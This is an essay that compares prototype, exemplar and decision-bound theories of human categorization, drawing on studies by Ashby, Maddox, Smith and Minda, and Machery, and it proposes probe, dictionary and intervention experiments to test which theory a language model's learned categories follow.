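Ashby and Maddox (1993), in *Relations between prototype, exemplar, and decision bound models of categorization*, put the rival models into a common mathematical form. A decision bound model assumes that people learn a boundary and respond according to which side of it an item falls on. In Ashby and Maddox's version of an exemplar model, people add up an item's similarity to the stored examples of each category, giving S_A and S_B, and answer A if:

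log S_A − log S_B > noise

The left side is zero along some line or curve, so this is also a boundary model. If the noise follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, the probability of answering A is:

P(A) = S_A^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ)

The exponent γ is larger when there is less noise. When γ is 1, this is the choice rule of the generalized context model. The same choices could therefore come from someone who picks at random in proportion to the similarities, or from someone who applies a boundary with a little noise.

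The same formula gives a prototype model if we replace the examples of each category with their average and let similarity fall exponentially with squared distance. The left side becomes the difference between two squared distances, which is the score of a nearest-mean probe, and the boundary is straight. Models with several prototypes per category lie between prototype and exemplar models, and *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that such a model becomes an exemplar model when each prototype stands for a single item.

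A companion study, *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization* (Maddox and Ashby, 1993), tested these models on people. Twelve people sorted rectangles or circles into categories best separated by a straight boundary. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the boundary model averaged 174.0, the exemplar model with a free γ averaged 176.7, and the generalized context model, with γ fixed at 1, averaged 198.1. Freeing γ, which changes the choice rule, improved the fit much more than replacing stored examples with a boundary did. When the best boundary was curved, the boundary model fit better than both exemplar models, so behaviour can sometimes separate particular versions of the theories.

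### What access to activations adds

*A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory* (Ashby and Rosedahl, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that looking for stored examples inside a model would tell the theories apart. It describes a brain-like network with many sensory units, each of which responds most to its preferred stimulus and less to stimuli that are less similar to it. Each correct answer strengthens the connections from the active sensory units to the unit for that answer. After training, the strength of a connection reflects the summed similarity between the sensory unit's preferred stimulus and the items learned so far.

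A researcher who looked inside this network would find connection strengths but no separate record of any item. Yet under certain assumptions, the network's choice probabilities are exactly those of the generalized context model. When Ashby and Rosedahl dropped four of the less realistic assumptions, the new predictions shared at least 95 per cent of their variance with the old ones in all four conditions they simulated.

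However, Ashby and Rosedahl also show how internal evidence can help. If people classified things by using the brain regions damaged in amnesia to retrieve memories of individual items, people with amnesia should be poor at learning categories. Many studies have found that they learn normally, although a few have found deficits. One patient who couldn't remember the previous day's session did slightly better than a healthy participant at the start of the next session. People with damage to the striatum, where Ashby and Rosedahl's network would be, learn categories badly. Fitting curves to healthy people's choices could not have provided this evidence.

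Researchers can do the equivalent much more precisely with a language model. They can disable one component, restore it, and rerun the same input, or compare copies of the model saved before and after it learned an item. They can also measure the model's activations directly, whereas psychologists usually have to infer how people represent items from similarity ratings. But researchers studying a model still have to choose a layer and a distance measure, and several processes could produce the same activation at that layer.

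### Several concepts of one category

Perhaps the theories needn't compete. Machery (2009), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, defines a concept as a body of information that people keep in long-term memory and use by default in most of their thinking about something. On this definition, one person can have several concepts of the same category. Two pieces of information belong to different concepts if using one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person treats both as equally authoritative. People may believe both that grandmothers have grey hair and that they are mothers of parents. These beliefs conflict over a young-looking grandmother, but most people defer to the second, so both can be part of one concept.

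Machery then argues that psychologists should probably give up the notion of a concept, and study prototypes, exemplars and theories separately. Supporters of hybrid theories reply that all three can be parts of a single concept. Bloch-Mullins (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality*, objects that the three can't be separated so neatly. Like Murphy and Medin, she thinks that something else, such as causal knowledge, must determine which attributes count towards similarity. But she argues that theories based on causal knowledge also depend on similarity.

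Others doubt that people use any information by default. Machery answers with one of Barsalou's own experiments, in which people took about the same time to confirm that skunks stink whether or not the sentence they had read was about a smell. But they were faster to confirm that a roof can be walked on when the sentence suggested it. Some information therefore seems to come to mind in every context.

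If Machery is right about people, a language model might also fit different theories in different tasks. It could use something like a definition to answer whether a penguin is a bird, and something like a prototype to continue a story about birdsong. Different layers might fit different theories too, but this would be weaker evidence that the model has several concepts, because the layers could be carrying out two stages of one process. For example, an early layer could compare an item with examples, and a later one could hold only the total of those comparisons.

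Based on Machery's first test, researchers could disrupt the information behind the model's answers in one task and see whether its answers in the other task get worse. If disrupting the information for either task leaves the answers in the other unharmed, the case for two concepts is fairly good.

### Old items, unseen prototypes and exceptions

Psychologists have tried to tell the theories apart by testing people on items for which simple versions of the theories make different predictions. People find it easier to classify items they have seen before than equally typical new ones, which favours the theory that they store examples. They also do well on prototypes they have never seen, but so does Hintzman's memory model, which stores only separate traces, so this result doesn't show that people store prototypes.

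*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* describes a 1977 experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth which shows that remembering an item is different from using it to classify. Participants learned to sort descriptions of fictional people into clubs. They were better at recognizing descriptions they had seen ten times than equally typical ones they had seen once, but classified both about equally well. Similarly, a language model might be able to recite a training sentence without using it to classify anything.

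Exceptions provide a sharper test. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) had students learn categories of nonsense words built around pairs of prototypes, such as "banuly" (000000) and "kepiro" (111111). Each category contained its prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and one exception, such as "kepilo" (111101), which belonged with "banuly" even though it differs from "kepiro" by only one letter. Students at first misclassified this exception and later got it right. No weighted sum of the letters can classify all 14 words correctly.

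In their second experiment, 16 students practised on these categories for 560 trials. Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student separately, because averaging over students puts the prototype model at a disadvantage. The prototype model had the smaller average error over the first 168 trials (0.47 against 0.56), and the exemplar model had the smaller average error over the last 168 (0.30 against 0.65). Smith and Minda concluded that people rely on prototypes at first and on memorized examples later.

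The method was checked on simulated learners, 500 who used prototypes and 500 who used exemplars. On average, the correct model fitted each group better. But the models differed in process as well as in what they stored. The prototype model added up matching letters, while the exemplar model multiplied similarities and had γ fixed at 1.

With a larger γ, an exemplar model can produce a similar shift without any change in what it stores. In the following table, only the effect of a mismatch changes. All the letters get equal attention, and γ is 3, within the range Maddox and Ashby found.

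| Item | Correct if each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.6 | Correct if by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 000000 | 98% | more than 99% |
| Exception, 111101 | 22% | 94% |

With the first setting, the model appears to use prototypes, since it nearly always classifies the prototype correctly and usually misclassifies the exception. With the second, it appears to use examples. If γ is 1, the model classifies the exception correctly at least 39 per cent of the time, which may help explain why the standard exemplar model fitted the early trials poorly.

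*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* reproduces the shift in another way. Its learner builds a tree whose leaves are individual items and whose branches summarize them, so it always has both items and summaries. Depending on one setting, it learns the exceptions immediately, midway through training, or not at all during the experiment. The shift is therefore good evidence that people's performance changes, but weaker evidence that they change from one kind of concept to another.

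### Photographs and rocks

Researchers have already combined these models with activations from neural networks. For *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (2020), Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths collected 511,400 decisions from people sorting 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as bird, cat and truck. They used image networks to place each photograph in a space, then tested how well prototype and exemplar models predicted people's choices in that space. The two kinds of model did about equally well. The 2019 preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, had concluded that prototype models did better.

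The choice of space mattered more than the choice of theory. In the preprint, every model predicted people's responses much worse with hand-designed image measurements, or with a network trained without labels, than with networks trained to recognize the ten categories. Such training makes the categories easier to separate with a simple boundary, which favours prototype models.

A follow-up, *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (2020), trained the network and the psychological model together. In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar had people learn types of rock. An exemplar model did better than a prototype model, even with large categories and delayed tests, which should favour prototypes. The space they used to represent the rocks came from people's judgements, not from a network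 trained on the categories, which might explain the different result.

All these studies modelled people's choices, so they reveal little about a network's own concepts. Chan and colleagues came closer by testing transformers' choices.

### An experiment on a language model

Smith and Minda's design could be adapted to a language model. Researchers would invent creatures with six yes/no attributes, such as whether they have stripes or sleep by day, and train an open model to give each creature one of two made-up names. They would describe each creature in many different wordings, save a copy of the model after each round of training, and repeat the experiment with the attributes shuffled, in case the model already associates some of them with each other. The training set would leave out both prototypes, so that they could serve as unseen test items:

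| Name | Ordinary members | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100000, 010000, 001000, 000010, 000001 | 111101 |
| B | 011111, 101111, 110111, 111011, 111110 | 000100 |

The most useful test items would be four new creatures in two pairs. The last column shows how often an exemplar model would answer B, assuming each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, γ is 1 and all attributes get equal attention.

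| New creature | Attributes shared with 111111 | Differs by one attribute from | Answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011101 | 4 | A's exception and one ordinary B | 52% |
| 011011 | 4 | two ordinary Bs | 91% |
| 100100 | 2 | B's exception and one ordinary A | 48% |
| 100010 | 2 | two ordinary As | 9% |

Within each pair, the only difference is that a 1 moves from the fourth place to the fifth. This changes any weighted sum by the same amount in both pairs, so if a model adds up evidence, its answer must shift towards the same name in both pairs, or in neither. The exemplar model's answer shifts towards B in the first pair and towards A in the second. A model that used prototypes and memorized only the exceptions would get the exceptions right but wouldn't show this crossover.

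Definitions and causal beliefs need versions of their own. No attribute is common to all the As or all the Bs, so neither name has a definition of the classical kind. A second set of creatures could have one, for instance "has stripes and sleeps by day". A third version would keep the original 12 creatures but add a story in which one attribute causes the others. Each theory then makes predictions for a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and an intervention:

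| Theory | Probe trained on ordinary members | Dictionary | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Puts exceptions on the wrong side at every layer | Latents for attributes and for each name | Changing an attribute moves the score by the same amount in every creature |
| Exemplar | Puts exceptions on the right side only after the layer that compares examples | Latents for single creatures, weaker on similar ones | Suppressing one creature's latent affects that creature and its neighbours |
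| Definition | Gives all creatures that meet the definition similar scores | Latents for the required attributes | Only the required attributes change the answer |
| Theory | Scores change with the story, though the creatures don't | A latent for the cause, active when the text mentions only its effects | Changing the cause matters more than changing an effect |

The probe and dictionary predictions are the weaker ones. A language model computes its answer as a weighted sum of the final activations, so a probe near the end of the network would largely reproduce that answer. A latent for a single creature could result from splitting, so researchers should trust it only if suppressing it has the predicted effect.

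The strongest intervention would be to train another copy of the model without A's exception, which is practical with only 12 creatures. With the same settings as before, the exemplar model's B answers would rise from 52 to 91 per cent for 011101 but only from 91 to 93 per cent for 011011. If the model instead used the average of each category, both creatures' scores would move towards B, with the score for 011011 moving about half as far as the score for 011101.

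Before interpreting the results, researchers should follow Smith and Minda and run the whole analysis on small networks built to use prototypes or stored examples, to see whether it identifies them correctly. Even a clear result would apply only to names learned in brief training, not to a word like "bird", which a model learns from a vast number of sentences. A clear crossover would also be compatible with a network like Ashby and Rosedahl's, which behaves as if it remembered every creature but stores only its connection strengths.
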